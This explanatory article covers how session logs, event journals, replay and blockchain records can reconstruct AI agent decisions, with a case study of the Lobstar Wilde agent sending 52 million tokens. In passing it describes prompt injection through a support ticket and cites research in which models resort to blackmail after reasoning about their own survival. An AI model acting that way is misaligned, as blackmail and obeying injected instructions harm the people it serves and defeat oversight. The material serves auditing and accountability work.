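# Audit and replay of AI agent decisions: what session logs and blockchain histories can and cannot reconstruct

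## What it means to reconstruct an agent's decision

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calls tools and acts on what they return. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and move money, and a single request can set off hundreds of steps that no person watches. After a mistake, an engineer, compliance officer or outside investigator has to work out what the agent did almost entirely from stored records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) defines auditability as the principle that an agent's decisions and actions must stay "reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties" during and after the run.

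In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish auditability from auditing and accountability. Auditing means reconstructing behaviour from the evidence, and accountability means being able to tell whether the agent complied with policy and who is responsible if it did not. They argue that an agent system cannot be accountable unless it is auditable.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, assembles the model's input, runs the tools and keeps the files. All the text the model receives for one step is its context. A tool call is a structured request in the model's output for the harness to do something, such as run a command or send a payment.

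*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how these parts fit together in OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the context to the model, which either requests a tool call or ends the loop by writing a final message to the user. If the model requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the result to the context and queries the model again.

Suppose a customer writes to a shop's refund agent that order A173 arrived broken and asks for the money back. This case is adapted from the customer-support example used throughout *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial by Hydari and Iqbal (2026). The harness builds the first context from the shop's instructions, its refund policy, a list of tools and the customer's ticket. Before acting, the model writes reasoning text for itself, which many papers call chain of thought. It notes that the customer wants a refund, so the order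 needs checking. Then it writes a call to the order-lookup tool with the order number. The harness runs the lookup and appends the result, a $60 lamp delivered four days ago. The model now receives everything from the first step plus this result, and it writes a second call, to pay the customer $60. The harness makes the payment and appends the confirmation. On the third pass, the model tells the customer that the money is on its way.

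The context grows with every pass, but each model can take in only a limited amount of text. When the context fills up, harnesses replace the older messages with a summary, a process called compaction. Codex does this automatically past a set threshold. In a long run, the context at step 200 may therefore no longer include what the model read at step 3.

Hydari and Iqbal treat each round of the loop as a step from one state of the whole system to the next. The state includes the user's goal, the conversation, any retrieved memory, the available tools and the outside environment. In each round the model produces an output, the harness parses it into an action, the environment returns an observation, and the harness adds all of this to the next state. The state is larger than the model's context. The shop's order database is part of the environment, for example, but the model received only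 the row that the lookup returned. An investigator who opens the database a week later sees data the model never received, and the row it did receive may have changed.

### Actions and decisions

The $60 payment is an action, and the decision is the agent's choice to make that payment given the information it had. A bank statement proves only that the payment was made.

The same line on the statement could have several explanations. Perhaps the lamp did arrive broken and the policy covers it. Perhaps the lookup tool returned another customer's order. Or the ticket may have contained a sentence written to look like an instruction from the shop, telling the agent to pay without checks (security researchers call this prompt injection). The amount and the recipient are the same in each case, but the shop has nothing to fix in the first, a faulty tool to repair in the second and an attacker to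 deal with in the third. An investigator needs the context to tell these cases apart.

Even the context does not fully determine the action. At each step a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software usually draws one at random using those probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy example in which the support agent has four options. The model gives 63.7% to looking up the order, 20.2% to escalating the case to a human, 14.2% to asking the customer a question and 1.9% to refusing the request. About one run in five would therefore escalate a ticket that most runs handle by looking up the order. One different token can change the rest of the run, since the next tool result depends on the call the agent made. A log of a single run shows which option was drawn but ordinarily leaves out how likely the others were.

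### Four questions for an audit

Published lists of what investigators want to know overlap considerably. In the scenario that opens *Auditable Agents*, an agent has emailed information it should not have disclosed, and Nian and colleagues ask what happened, whether the system followed policy and who was responsible. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a security team asks which documents the agent read, which messages it sent, under whose authority and with what approvals. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a catalogue of software design patterns, recommends recording why the agent decided to act as well as what happened. Four questions cover most of these points: what did the agent do, what information did it have, why did it act, and who authorised the action?

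**What did the agent do?** Answering this requires the tool, the arguments and the result. A log entry showing that the refund tool ran, but not the amount or recipient, is close to useless. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a report on an open-source recorder for agent runs, proposes also capturing network traffic, because an agent framework logs only what its developers chose to log.

Reconstructing an agent's decision requires knowing what the agent was working from, which is mostly its context but also includes the model version and settings. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's own underwriters later find unsuitable for the customer. When the complaint reaches the review team months later, the team has to establish which version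 of the model was live, which prompt templates and generation settings were active, and whether anyone had pushed an emergency fix. In many current deployments, according to the paper, those facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

**Why did it act?** This is the hardest of the four questions to answer, because a record can preserve the reasons the model gave without showing that they produced the action.

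**Who authorised it?** The refund involved two authorisations. Someone earlier gave the agent access to the shop's money, and then someone or something permitted this particular payment, such as an employee who clicked "approve" or a rule in the shop's instructions. The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose mostly helps to trace the earlier authorisation. It is a chronological, tamper-evident record that links each technical change to its approvals and waivers, so that an organisation can establish "what changed, when, and who authorized it".

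Seyedkazemi Ardebili also asks whether anyone can trust the record. The other four questions depend on this one, since someone could forge a log that contains answers to all four. Nian and colleagues include it in a five-part framework for judging whether a system is auditable.

### The records, and who can change them

Session state is everything the agent system holds at a given moment (context, memory files, settings, unfinished work). The harness writes it and keeps overwriting it, and whoever administers the machine can change it. The message log, or transcript, is the stored sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results. The harness writes it entry by entry, and anyone with write access to the storage can edit it later. The on-chain record is a blockchain's transactions and the state that results from them. The network's computers write it after the holder of an account's key has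 signed a transaction, and no single party can ordinarily rewrite it.

According to OpenClaw's *Session state on disk*, the open-source agent's database holds both mutable state, such as the current session and token counters, and an append-only transcript with the conversation, tool calls and compaction summaries. "Append-only" here means that OpenClaw's own code only adds to the transcript. Someone could still alter it by opening the database file with another program.

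Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stores its logs on the user's own computer, and Willison (2025) complained that it deletes them after 30 days by default. Anthropic's *Claude directory*, which documents these files, warns that they are unencrypted and protected only by the operating system's file permissions. The person whose use of the agent is in question may therefore be able to edit the log.

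Cryptographic hashes can help reveal edits to a log. A hash is a short fingerprint of data. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one comma gives a completely different hash, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches. If each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, a later edit breaks the chain from that point on. An editor who controls the entire log could still recompute all the hashes, but a copy of the latest hash kept by someone else would expose the change.

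A digital signature lets anyone with a public key check that the holder of the matching private key signed exactly this data. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs each web request so that the receiving site can distinguish the agent from an impostor. A valid signature does not show that the signed content is true, because a harness can also sign a false log entry.

A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. They gather signed transactions into blocks, and each block includes the hash of the previous one. They follow a shared rule for choosing the next block, so a forger would have to get the rest of the network to accept the altered history. If the shop paid refunds in a digital currency, the chain would record the paying account, the receiving account, the amount and the time. The ticket, the policy and the order record would stay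 in the shop's own files. The shop could also publish a hash of its message log on the blockchain, which is called anchoring, to show that the log existed in that form when the hash was published. It would still have to keep the log itself, because the chain would hold only the hash.

### Three meanings of replay

Playback means stepping through a recorded run using the model's recorded answers instead of running the model. Re-execution means running the same model again on the same input to see whether it gives the same output. Resampling means running the model many times from one point in a recorded run, often with an edited input, to measure how frequently it acts in a given way.

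For the refund, playback would let an investigator confirm that the lookup had returned a $60 order before the agent paid. Re-execution would test whether the model generates the payment call again when given the same context. Resampling would let the investigator run the step a hundred times with the suspicious sentence in the ticket and a hundred times without it, then compare how often the agent pays.

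People call all of these "replay", but the word has opposite meanings in two widely used tools. In LangChain's *Use time travel*, part of the documentation for the agent framework LangGraph, a replay resumes from a saved checkpoint and reruns everything after it, including model calls, so the results may differ. In the documentation of Temporal, a platform that restores long-running programs after a crash, a replay reruns the program's code but takes the results of model calls and other outside work from the stored history. Mistral AI's *Events* describes replay in the same way as Temporal's documentation.

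If an investigator reports that "we replayed the run and the agent paid again", the meaning depends on the kind of replay. In Temporal's sense, the statement is almost guaranteed to be true, because the replay takes the payment from the record. In LangGraph's sense, it means that the model was sampled once more and again chose to pay. The shop may also have paid the customer a second time, because LangGraph's replay resends requests to outside services.

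Research papers also use "replay" in different senses. In Mudasiru's *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (2026), it means serving recorded exchanges to the agent with its network access cut off. In *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), it means running the recorded steps again, and the tool reports how often the actions match because hosted models can answer differently each time. Seyedkazemi Ardebili counts five modes as replay, but insists that running an agent again is "a new experiment, not a reproduction". *The Log is the Agent* (2026) treats a successful replay in its strict mode as proof that the run is reproducible. But that replay uses stored responses instead of calling the model, so it tests the software around the model and doesn't show what the model would do a second time.

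Fresh runs can also differ in what they test. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled rerun, in which the environment is frozen. If the refund agent behaves differently in a live rerun, the cause may be the model, or someone may have updated the order database since the original run.

### Monitoring and explanation

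Monitoring means watching an agent while it works, sometimes with the power to stop it. A monitor that holds back every refund above $100 may prevent a serious loss, but it lets a mistaken $60 refund through, and whether anyone can reconstruct that decision depends on what the system stored. Nian and colleagues argue that blocked actions need records too, because an operator still has to be able to explain why the system blocked them, and that a human override needs a record of who made it. The same checkpoint can monitor actions and record them. They cite tests of Aegis, a program from their own group that inspects each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record of the call and the verdict. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is negligible compared with the seconds a model typically takes to answer.

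An explanation is a claim about what caused the action, and the obvious place to look for one is the agent's own reasoning text. The first difficulty is access. Bolin shows that Codex receives the model's reasoning as a readable summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's server can decrypt, so a user who saves both still cannot read the full text.

Even the full text of an agent's reasoning would not settle why it acted. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied test scenarios in which models resort to blackmail and sometimes write about their own survival beforehand. When they resampled the reasoning, they found that those sentences had only a small effect on whether the model went on to blackmail, although a reader of the transcript would naturally take self-preservation for the motive. Similarly, if a refund agent writes "the item arrived damaged, so the policy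 allows a refund" and then pays, the log is good evidence that the model wrote the sentence, but an investigator has to use further runs to test whether the agent would have paid without it.

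## A mistaken transfer of 52 million tokens, traced through three kinds of record

On 22 February 2026 an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away its entire holding of a cryptocurrency named after it. A stranger on X had asked it for 4 SOL (about $320), the currency of the Solana blockchain. The agent sent 52,439,283 LOBSTAR tokens, worth between $250,000 and $450,000 on paper. The agent's software saved its state and its transcripts, and a public blockchain recorded the transfer, so all three kinds of record exist.

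The agent ran on OpenClaw, which *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes as a long-running system in which stored state from earlier exchanges shapes later behaviour. The agent's operator, OpenAI employee Nik Pash, explained the loss in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, posted on Substack under the name pashpashpash. Most of what is publicly known about what happened inside the agent comes from that post.

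### The payment and its value

Pash had given the agent a wallet holding $50,000 in SOL, an X account and access to trading services. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, the agent's task was to turn the money into $1 million, and Pash told it to make no mistakes. Strangers soon created LOBSTAR, a memecoin (a token that people trade largely as a joke), gave the agent's wallet about 5% of the supply and named the wallet as the recipient of trading fees. When people begged from the agent on X, it would buy a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, send them the tokens and post a mocking comment.

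The request on 22 February came from a user called treasure David, whose uncle had supposedly caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent made the transfer at 4:32 pm UTC and, as HodlFM reports, replied on X with a link to the transaction. The link connects an otherwise unexplained transfer to a particular conversation.

The dollar figures vary because the blockchain stores the number of tokens but not their dollar price, and the price was changing fast. CoinMarketCap's *Lobstar price* lists a low of $0.0002105 on 20 February and a high of $0.01534 on 23 February, a 73-fold rise in three days. Oramas (2026), in *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User*, values the tokens at $250,000 at the time of the transfer and more than $420,000 later. Le (2026), in *AI Trading Agent Accidentally Sends Entire $441,780 Memecoin Stack to X User*, values them at $441,780 at the time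 of the transfer. Pash's figure is $450,000.

The lower figure is probably more accurate. In a post soon after the transfer, the agent put the loss at "a quarter million dollars". If the transferred tokens were worth $441,780, the whole supply would be worth about $8.4 million, which is close to the value HodlFM reports after the price had crashed and recovered, so some outlets may have valued the transfer at a later price.

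The recipient began selling within about 15 minutes and received far less than the tokens' paper value, because there were too few buyers for so many tokens at the going price. Godbole (2026), in *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile*, puts the proceeds at $40,000, citing Solscan, a website for looking up Solana transactions. Le says about $50,000. MEXC's *SOL AI bot misfires, sends $250k LOBSTAR, holder nets ~$6k* (2026) reports that the recipient reinvested the proceeds and ended up with a few thousand dollars. An investigator could check all these figures against the public record, but would have to decide which later trades to count.

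### From a crashed session to a wrong balance

Pash describes three layers of memory in OpenClaw. The first is the conversation context, which OpenClaw also saves to a transcript file. The second is the workspace files, which are notes on disk about the agent's personality, tools and long-term knowledge. OpenClaw inserts them into the model's instructions at the start of every session. The third is a search index that lets the agent search those notes by meaning. When the context is nearly full, OpenClaw runs a "memory flush", a background step that prompts the agent to write anything important into its notes, and then compacts the context.

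The trouble started with a tool call whose name was longer than 200 characters. Pash never found out where the name came from. The model provider's server rejected any request containing the name before it reached the model. Because an agent resends its conversation with each request, that one malformed message blocked every later step. The agent had been inactive for more than six hours when Pash noticed.

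Pash first tried to compact the conversation by hand and got the same error, because compaction needs the model to write a summary and the model couldn't be reached while the bad message was in the request. The remaining option was to start a new session with an empty conversation. No memory flush had run, because OpenClaw triggers one when the context approaches its size limit, and this session had failed for a different reason.

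The new session loaded the workspace files, so the agent still had its personality, tools and notes. The notes did not mention the 52 million tokens, because the agent had come across that balance while working and never written it down. Pash asked it to catch up by reading the earlier conversations. From these it recovered the habit of buying tokens and sending them to beggars, but not the fact that its wallet already held a large amount of the same token.

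Then the request for 4 SOL arrived. By Pash's account, the agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR, checked its balance, found 52 million tokens and assumed it had just bought all of them. It then sent them all. A balance check made only after a purchase cannot distinguish new tokens from old ones. If the agent had also checked its balance beforehand, it could have subtracted that figure from the later one to find how many tokens it had bought.

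### What the agent lost and what an auditor lost

Pash writes that the agent's earlier tool calls, replies and balance checks did not survive the reset. They were lost from the agent's context, but its old transcripts were still readable. The agent caught up by reading them and found its past purchases and gifts there. The provider had rejected the conversation when OpenClaw submitted it as a structured request, but a tool could still open the same file and return its contents as ordinary text.

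An investigator with access to Pash's computer could presumably also have opened the file and searched it for the first mention of the 52 million tokens. The allocation was no longer in the agent's context when it chose how much to send.

It is less clear whether the agent saw the figure again while catching up. It may have read only part of the old transcripts, or read a line containing the balance and not used it. Pash's post describes the catch-up in two ways. In the narrative, Pash tells the agent to read their past Telegram conversations, but in the technical explanation, the agent reads transcripts using OpenClaw's session-logs skill. A Telegram chat would contain what Pash and the agent had written to each other, whereas a full transcript should also contain the results of balance checks. If the agent opened the transcripts, the correct figure may have been available to it. The log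 of the new session should show which source the agent opened and what text it received.

The workspace files are weaker evidence than the transcripts. The agent regularly rewrote SOUL.md, the file that defines its personality, as it read new books, so unless Pash had kept a backup, a copy opened a week later might differ from the one the new session loaded. The crash also meant that the agent never wrote the notes a memory flush would have prompted, so an auditor can't see what it would have chosen to keep. That loss is fairly small if the full transcript exists.

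### The decimal explanation

Another explanation was circulating within a day. PANews' *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde may have "gifted" $250,000* (2026), citing the crypto news outlet The Block, reports speculation that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but sent a thousand times too many because it misread a response from an API (the interface through which one program requests data from another). Chloe's *"Uncle was pinched by a lobster" tricked out of 440,000 dollars* (2026) presents this theory alongside Pash's account and treats both failures as contributing to the loss.

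The claim about the price is easy to check. Reported valuations of everything the agent sent range from $250,000 to $450,000, so 52,439 tokens, a thousandth of the total, were worth between $250 and $450. A market report on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, gives a SOL price of $79.85 from around that time, which makes 4 SOL worth about $319. For 52,439 tokens to be worth $319, LOBSTAR had to trade at about $0.0061, and the whole holding had to be worth about $319,000. That total is within the reported range but matches neither of the usual figures. At the lower valuation, 4 SOL would have bought about 67,000 tokens, and at the higher one about 37,000.

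An intended transfer of 52,439 tokens is plausible, but the price is only weak evidence for it. Chloe cites no message or tool call in which the agent named that amount. The figure is the amount sent with its last three digits removed, and someone could have arrived at it by noticing that a thousandth of the holding was worth roughly what the stranger had asked for.

A mix-up over decimal places could plausibly cause such an error. Solana software handles amounts as whole numbers of a currency's smallest unit. SOL has nine decimal places, while tokens from the launch site pump.fun normally have six. The contract address that Bitquery's *Lobstar Token on Solana* gives for LOBSTAR ends in "pump", which suggests it came from there. If the agent's code used nine places for a token with six, it would send exactly a thousand times too much. Le describes a slightly different mistake, confusing whole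 tokens with their smallest units, which would make the amount wrong by a factor of a million for a token with six decimal places.

### Testing both accounts against the blockchain

Comparing three numbers would largely settle the matter: the wallet's LOBSTAR balance before the purchase, the amount the agent bought, and the amount it sent. If Pash is right, the first two should add up to the third, leaving no LOBSTAR in the wallet. At the reported valuations, $300 would have bought between 35,000 and 63,000 tokens, so the wallet should have held about 52.4 million beforehand.

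Under the decimal theory, the amount sent should be a thousand times what the agent intended, regardless of the wallet's balance. That amount would equal the full balance, down to the last token, only by a remarkable coincidence. The transfer would have failed if the balance had been smaller and left tokens in the wallet if it had been larger.

The published evidence indicates that the agent transferred its full balance. Le says that blockchain records show the entire balance leaving in one transaction. Le's article is not a strong source, since ChatGPT refined it, according to a note at the end. But SolanaFloor also reports that the agent sent its entire holdings, and both Pash and the agent said so publicly. None of them gives the balance before the purchase or the number of tokens bought. Both figures should be recoverable, because Solana's transaction data include the token balances before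 and after each transaction.

The approximate share of the supply cannot replace those figures. CoinMarketCap lists a total supply of 999.76 million tokens, 5% of which is just under 50 million. The agent sent about 2.45 million more than that. At the valuations reported for the day, the extra tokens were worth between $12,000 and $21,000, so a single $300 purchase cannot account for them. The strangers may have given the wallet slightly more than 5%, or the agent may have had tokens left over from earlier purchases. At the low of 20 February, 2.45 million tokens would have cost only about $500.

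SolanaFloor reports that the agent had earlier been sending small amounts to people who asked for help. If the blockchain shows purchases followed by transfers of matching size, while the large allocation stayed in the wallet, then the agent had previously handled both the token's decimals and its own balance correctly. Something must then have changed before the transfer to treasure David, and the session reset is an obvious candidate. This would count against a permanent fault in the payment tool, but it would not rule out a mistake in the new session, particularly if the agent had to work out again how to make a transfer.

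A full-balance transfer therefore fits Pash's explanation much better than the simple decimal theory. But a mixed version would leave the same trace. The agent might have checked its balance after the purchase, misread 52,439,283 tokens as about 52,439, concluded that this was what it had just bought, and sent the whole balance. In one respect this is easier to believe than Pash's version. At around half a cent per token, $300 buys tens of thousands of tokens, so a balance of about 52,439 would have looked right to the agent, while 52 million should have looked wrong. The purchase, balance and transfer are the same in both versions, so the blockchain cannot show which one happened. The new session's log might, if it includes the balance result and the agent's reasoning text.

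If the agent first bought about $300 worth of tokens, it had understood roughly how much the stranger wanted and went wrong later. That would conflict with an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), which says in a summary marked as AI-generated that the agent misinterpreted a request for a small donation. However, the agent wrote in its own post that it had tried to send "four dollars". This may have been loose wording or a real confusion between dollars and SOL, though a $300 purchase would make the confusion unlikely.

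Godbole also reports speculation that the episode was a publicity stunt. A deliberate transfer from the same wallet would look the same on the blockchain as a mistaken one. Investigators could look for earlier payments between the recipient and wallets linked to Pash, although finding none would not prove that the two were strangers. There was something to gain from the attention, since Pash writes that trading fees helped bring the agent's wallet above $300,000 by the end of the day. That gain is not evidence of a stunt, but it is a reason to examine the logs themselves as well as Pash's description of them.

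### The four audit questions

The table applies the four audit questions to the decision to send the tokens. Its first two columns rely on Pash's description of what OpenClaw stores, because the post quotes the error message but not the log of the payment session. The explanation of why the agent sent everything comes from its operator. If the reports of a full-balance transfer are right, the blockchain supports the part of that explanation about the balance, but it cannot confirm what the agent thought that balance was.

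| Question | Session state | Message log | On-chain record |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | The new session's context should include the transfer call and its result while the session lasts. | The log should contain the purchase, the balance check and the transfer, with amounts and results. | The wallet sent 52,439,283 LOBSTAR to the stranger's wallet at 4:32 pm UTC on 22 February. |
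| What information did it have? | The workspace files did not mention the large allocation, according to Pash. Later edits may have changed those files. | The log should show the request, the balance result and whatever the agent read while catching up. | The wallet's true balance is available for any moment, but not what the agent read. |
| Why did it act? | The missing note about the allocation fits Pash's account but does not prove it. | Any reasoning text from before the transfer would help to separate a misattributed balance from a misread number. | A full-balance transfer counts against the simple decimal theory. It leaves the mixed version and a deliberate stunt open. |
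| Who authorised it? | The agent's settings gave it use of the wallet. | Pash told the agent to carry on as before. The post mentions no approval for this payment. | The wallet's key signed the transfer. The signature does not show whether the agent or a person initiated it. |

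## What session state and message logs keep and lose

Lobstar Wilde's transcript survived the crash that emptied its context, but a transcript doesn't record the exact input the model received at a given step. The harness builds a new input before each step from several sources, and the stored messages are only one of them.

### How a harness assembles the context

For the refund agent's second step, the harness would typically start with the system prompt, which contains the shop's standing instructions. It then adds the tool definitions, which give each tool's name, purpose and arguments so that the model can write valid calls. After these, it adds memory files, such as notes on this customer from earlier sessions, and any documents retrieved by search, such as the refund policy. The session's earlier messages, including the order lookup and its result, come last. The harness sends all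 of this to the model as one long text.

A message log corresponds roughly to the conversation history, which is only one part of the system's state as Hydari and Iqbal define it. The harness builds the model's context from the broader state and may leave out part of the conversation, so the model can receive different inputs in two runs with identical message logs.

A message log can omit some of what the model received. System prompts and tool definitions usually come from settings and code, and memory files come from disk, so a harness can log every message and still leave them out. If a shop rewrote its refund policy on Tuesday, Monday's messages may not show which version the agent used.

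A transcript can also contain more than the agent received. Some harnesses shorten long tool results before sending them, or replace older results with placeholders, while the transcript keeps the full text. Someone reading that transcript would think the agent had facts it never received.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that even a saved copy of the request can be incomplete. Language model servers keep a KV cache, which stores intermediate results for text they have already processed so they don't have to compute them again. In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested cases where an agent abandoned a line of work but the server kept the cache. The leftover cache changed the decision under test in 25 of 63 cases, although the request no longer contained the abandoned text. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Shah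 and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly in long sessions where the server carries its cache from one turn to the next, so it probably affects a minority of agents.

For most systems, saving the exact request at every step would show exactly what the model received, but it takes a lot of space. If each of 200 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the transcript is 200,000 tokens long, while the 200 requests total about 20 million because each one repeats everything before it. Storing each piece once and logging an ordered list of hashes for every step takes less space, but the pieces must still be kept along with the hashes.

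### Snapshots and event journals

A snapshot is a copy of the state at one moment. An investigator can read the state at that moment directly from it, but rarely has a snapshot from the exact step in dispute, and one taken at the end of the day includes every change made after that step.

An event journal stores the changes instead. The harness appends each change as it happens, and an investigator rebuilds the state by starting from a known point and applying the events in order:

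state after event t = f(state before event t, event t)

Here f is the rule for applying an event, such as one round of the agent loop. Akka sells such journals, and its guide *How do you reconstruct what an agent knew when it decided?* contrasts them with ordinary application logs. Application logs contain whatever an engineer chose to write down, and an investigator has to infer the state from them.

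Suppose the shop's agent can refund up to $100 per customer per month and sends anything above that to a human. The agent keeps the running total in a memory file. The table shows that total through six events, first with a complete journal and then with one missing the third event.

| Event | Total with the complete journal | Total without event 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The harness opens a session and loads the memory file. | $0 | $0 |
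| 2. The agent pays $60 for the lamp. | $0 | $0 |
| 3. The agent writes the $60 to its memory file. | $60 | $0 |
| 4. The customer asks for $50 for a broken vase. | $60 | $0 |
| 5. The agent looks up the vase and confirms the price. | $60 | $0 |
| 6. The agent passes the request to a human. | $60 | $0 |

With the complete journal, event 6 is correct, because $60 and $50 make $110. Without event 3, the rebuilt total is $0 and the agent seems to have refused a $50 refund that it was allowed to pay. The investigator would then look for the fault in the model instead of the journal.

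The payment in event 2 suggests that the agent made the note, but doesn't prove it. The agent might have paid and never made the note, much as Lobstar Wilde never wrote down its token balance. In that case, $0 is the right reconstruction and the refusal does need explaining. Numbering the events would reveal that someone had deleted event 3, but not that the harness had never sent the memory write to the journal.

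Replay can exactly reconstruct only changes that pass through the journal, although Akka's guide promises an exact reconstruction "including the parts nobody thought to log". Many agents can edit their own notes by running a command, and the journal may then contain the command but not the new contents of the file. The reconstruction also depends on f, which is part of the harness's code. Replaying last month's events with this month's code may produce a state that never existed, so an investigator needs the old code. Running old events through changed code is still a sensible way to test a fix, as Akka recommends.

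Using both methods can reveal gaps in the record. If the harness had also saved a snapshot after event 5, the $60 in it would not have matched the rebuilt $0.

### Compaction

Compaction replaces older messages in the agent's context with a summary. An investigator can still read the original messages if the harness keeps them, as OpenClaw does in its transcript, alongside the summaries. If the harness overwrites them, only the summary remains.

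The summaries can omit constraints that users set on a task. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of these constraints remained after compaction. Shah and Kathrotia give the average as 17%, and report that most were preserved when a separate pass extracted them and pinned them in the context.

A full transcript can mislead an investigator if it doesn't mark where compaction happened. Suppose a manager tells the refund agent at step 3 never to refund a card other than the one used for the purchase. At step 150 the harness compacts the context into a summary that omits the instruction, and at step 200 the agent refunds a different card. From the original messages alone, an investigator would conclude that the agent had ignored an instruction. If the log also kept the summary and the step at which it replaced those messages, the investigator could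 see that the agent no longer had the instruction.

Similar losses occur in long-term memory when a harness merges older notes. A note that "the customer says a manager approved $500" may become "a manager approved $500". Zhan and colleagues (2026) call this authority collapse in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, and Shah and Kathrotia report that it occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations of memory system and model tested. The merged note looks like good evidence of an approval unless the harness also keeps a link to its source.

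### Crashes and retries

A crash loses whatever the harness has not yet saved, so the order in which it logs events matters. If it logs a payment only after the payment tool returns, a crash just after the payment leaves no record of it. If it logs the call before running the tool and the result afterwards, the same crash leaves a call with no result, and the investigator knows to ask the payment company whether the money moved.

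Recovery can remove more evidence. Some harnesses return the agent to an earlier checkpoint and cut the later turns from the session history, but this doesn't undo emails or payments sent during those turns. Unless the harness has archived the turns it cut, the shop has a refund on its bank statement and nothing in the current history that explains it.

An agent that resumes after a crash or retries a task may also use one human approval several times, because the system issues a new single-use token for each attempt. Xu and colleagues (2026), cited by Shah and Kathrotia, found in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* that preventing this required a lasting count of how often the agent had used each approval. A log entry showing that an employee clicked "approve" would not show that the agent used that approval to pay twice.

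Harnesses also retry failed calls, often without involving the model. Suppose the payment company processes the $60 refund but its reply arrives too late, so the harness sends the request again. The customer receives $120, but a log that keeps only the successful retry shows $60.

The model's own output can disappear in the same way. If the model's first tool call fails a format check, the harness may discard it and ask for another. An investigator who finds a correct $60 call would want to know that the discarded one was for $600. Hydari and Iqbal list retries, timeouts and fallback routes among the reasons why two runs of the same agent differ. If the log omits these events, an investigator may attribute a difference to the model when the harness caused it.

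### Sub-agents with separate logs

An agent can hand part of its work to a sub-agent, which has its own context and often its own log. The main agent's log contains the task it assigned and the answer it received. If the refund agent asks a sub-agent whether order A173 arrived damaged and gets back "yes, refund approved", the decision to pay looks reasonable in the refund agent's log. If a malicious sentence produced that answer, the sentence may appear only in the sub-agent's log, and an investigator needs an identifier shared by both logs to find the right sub-agent log.

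The cause of a failure can be hard to find even when every log is in one place. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built the Who&When benchmark from failed runs by groups of agents and tested whether automated methods could find the agent and step responsible. According to Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, the best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs but the decisive step in only 14.2%. Newer methods that trace how each event depends on earlier ones have done better on the benchmark, but they have to infer those dependencies. A harness could instead record which message each agent used.

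### Changes in the model and the outside world

Companies usually rent their models from a vendor, which can update a model without telling them. Ren and colleagues warn that the version a firm tested may therefore not be the one that made a disputed trade. A useful log contains both the model name in the request and the exact version named in the response. Hydari and Iqbal note that even when the version stays the same, a vendor's routing, numerical precision and grouping of requests can slightly alter the model's probabilities.

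The log should also include settings such as temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, and the version of the harness. Shah and Kathrotia cite a comparison in which coding-agent harnesses running the same model differed by a factor of up to 40 in tokens used per solved task.

The model also uses knowledge from its training, and no log of the run contains that knowledge. Vendors publish a cutoff date for it, but the date may be wrong. In the *HindsightBench* tests, which Ren and colleagues summarise, the actual cutoffs of models released in 2026 fell three to six months before the stated dates. The training data of a trading agent's model may therefore lack news of a company's losses, even if that news came out before the stated cutoff.

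Web pages, databases and prices keep changing after the agent reads them. This hardly matters if the log contains the full tool result, but if it contains only the call, the investigator has to repeat the lookup and may get a different answer. Agents that work through a screen are harder to audit, because nobody can retake an old screenshot, and many harnesses shrink older images or replace them with short descriptions.

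The log should also keep the exact characters. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (2026), Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov altered headlines on a single day using look-alike letters and hidden text, which cut trading agents' annual returns by 3.67 percentage points on average and by up to 17.70. A person comparing an altered headline in a printed log with the original might see no difference.

### What tracing tools record by default

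Many companies already collect traces of their software to find faults and control costs. A trace consists of spans, each a timed record of one operation, such as a model call or a tool run. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats for traces, including one for generative AI.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires a span to record the type of operation, the provider and, where available, the name of the requested model. It recommends recording the responding model, the sampling settings and the token counts. Instructions, input and output messages, and tool definitions are opt-in. For a tool run, the tool's name is recommended, but its arguments and result are opt-in.

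With these defaults, a trace of the lamp refund would show which model ran, roughly how much text it read and wrote, and when the refund tool ran. It would not show the amount, the recipient, the ticket or the policy. OpenTelemetry leaves this content out by default because prompts are often large and may contain personal data that operations staff should not see. For production systems, it suggests storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the trace.

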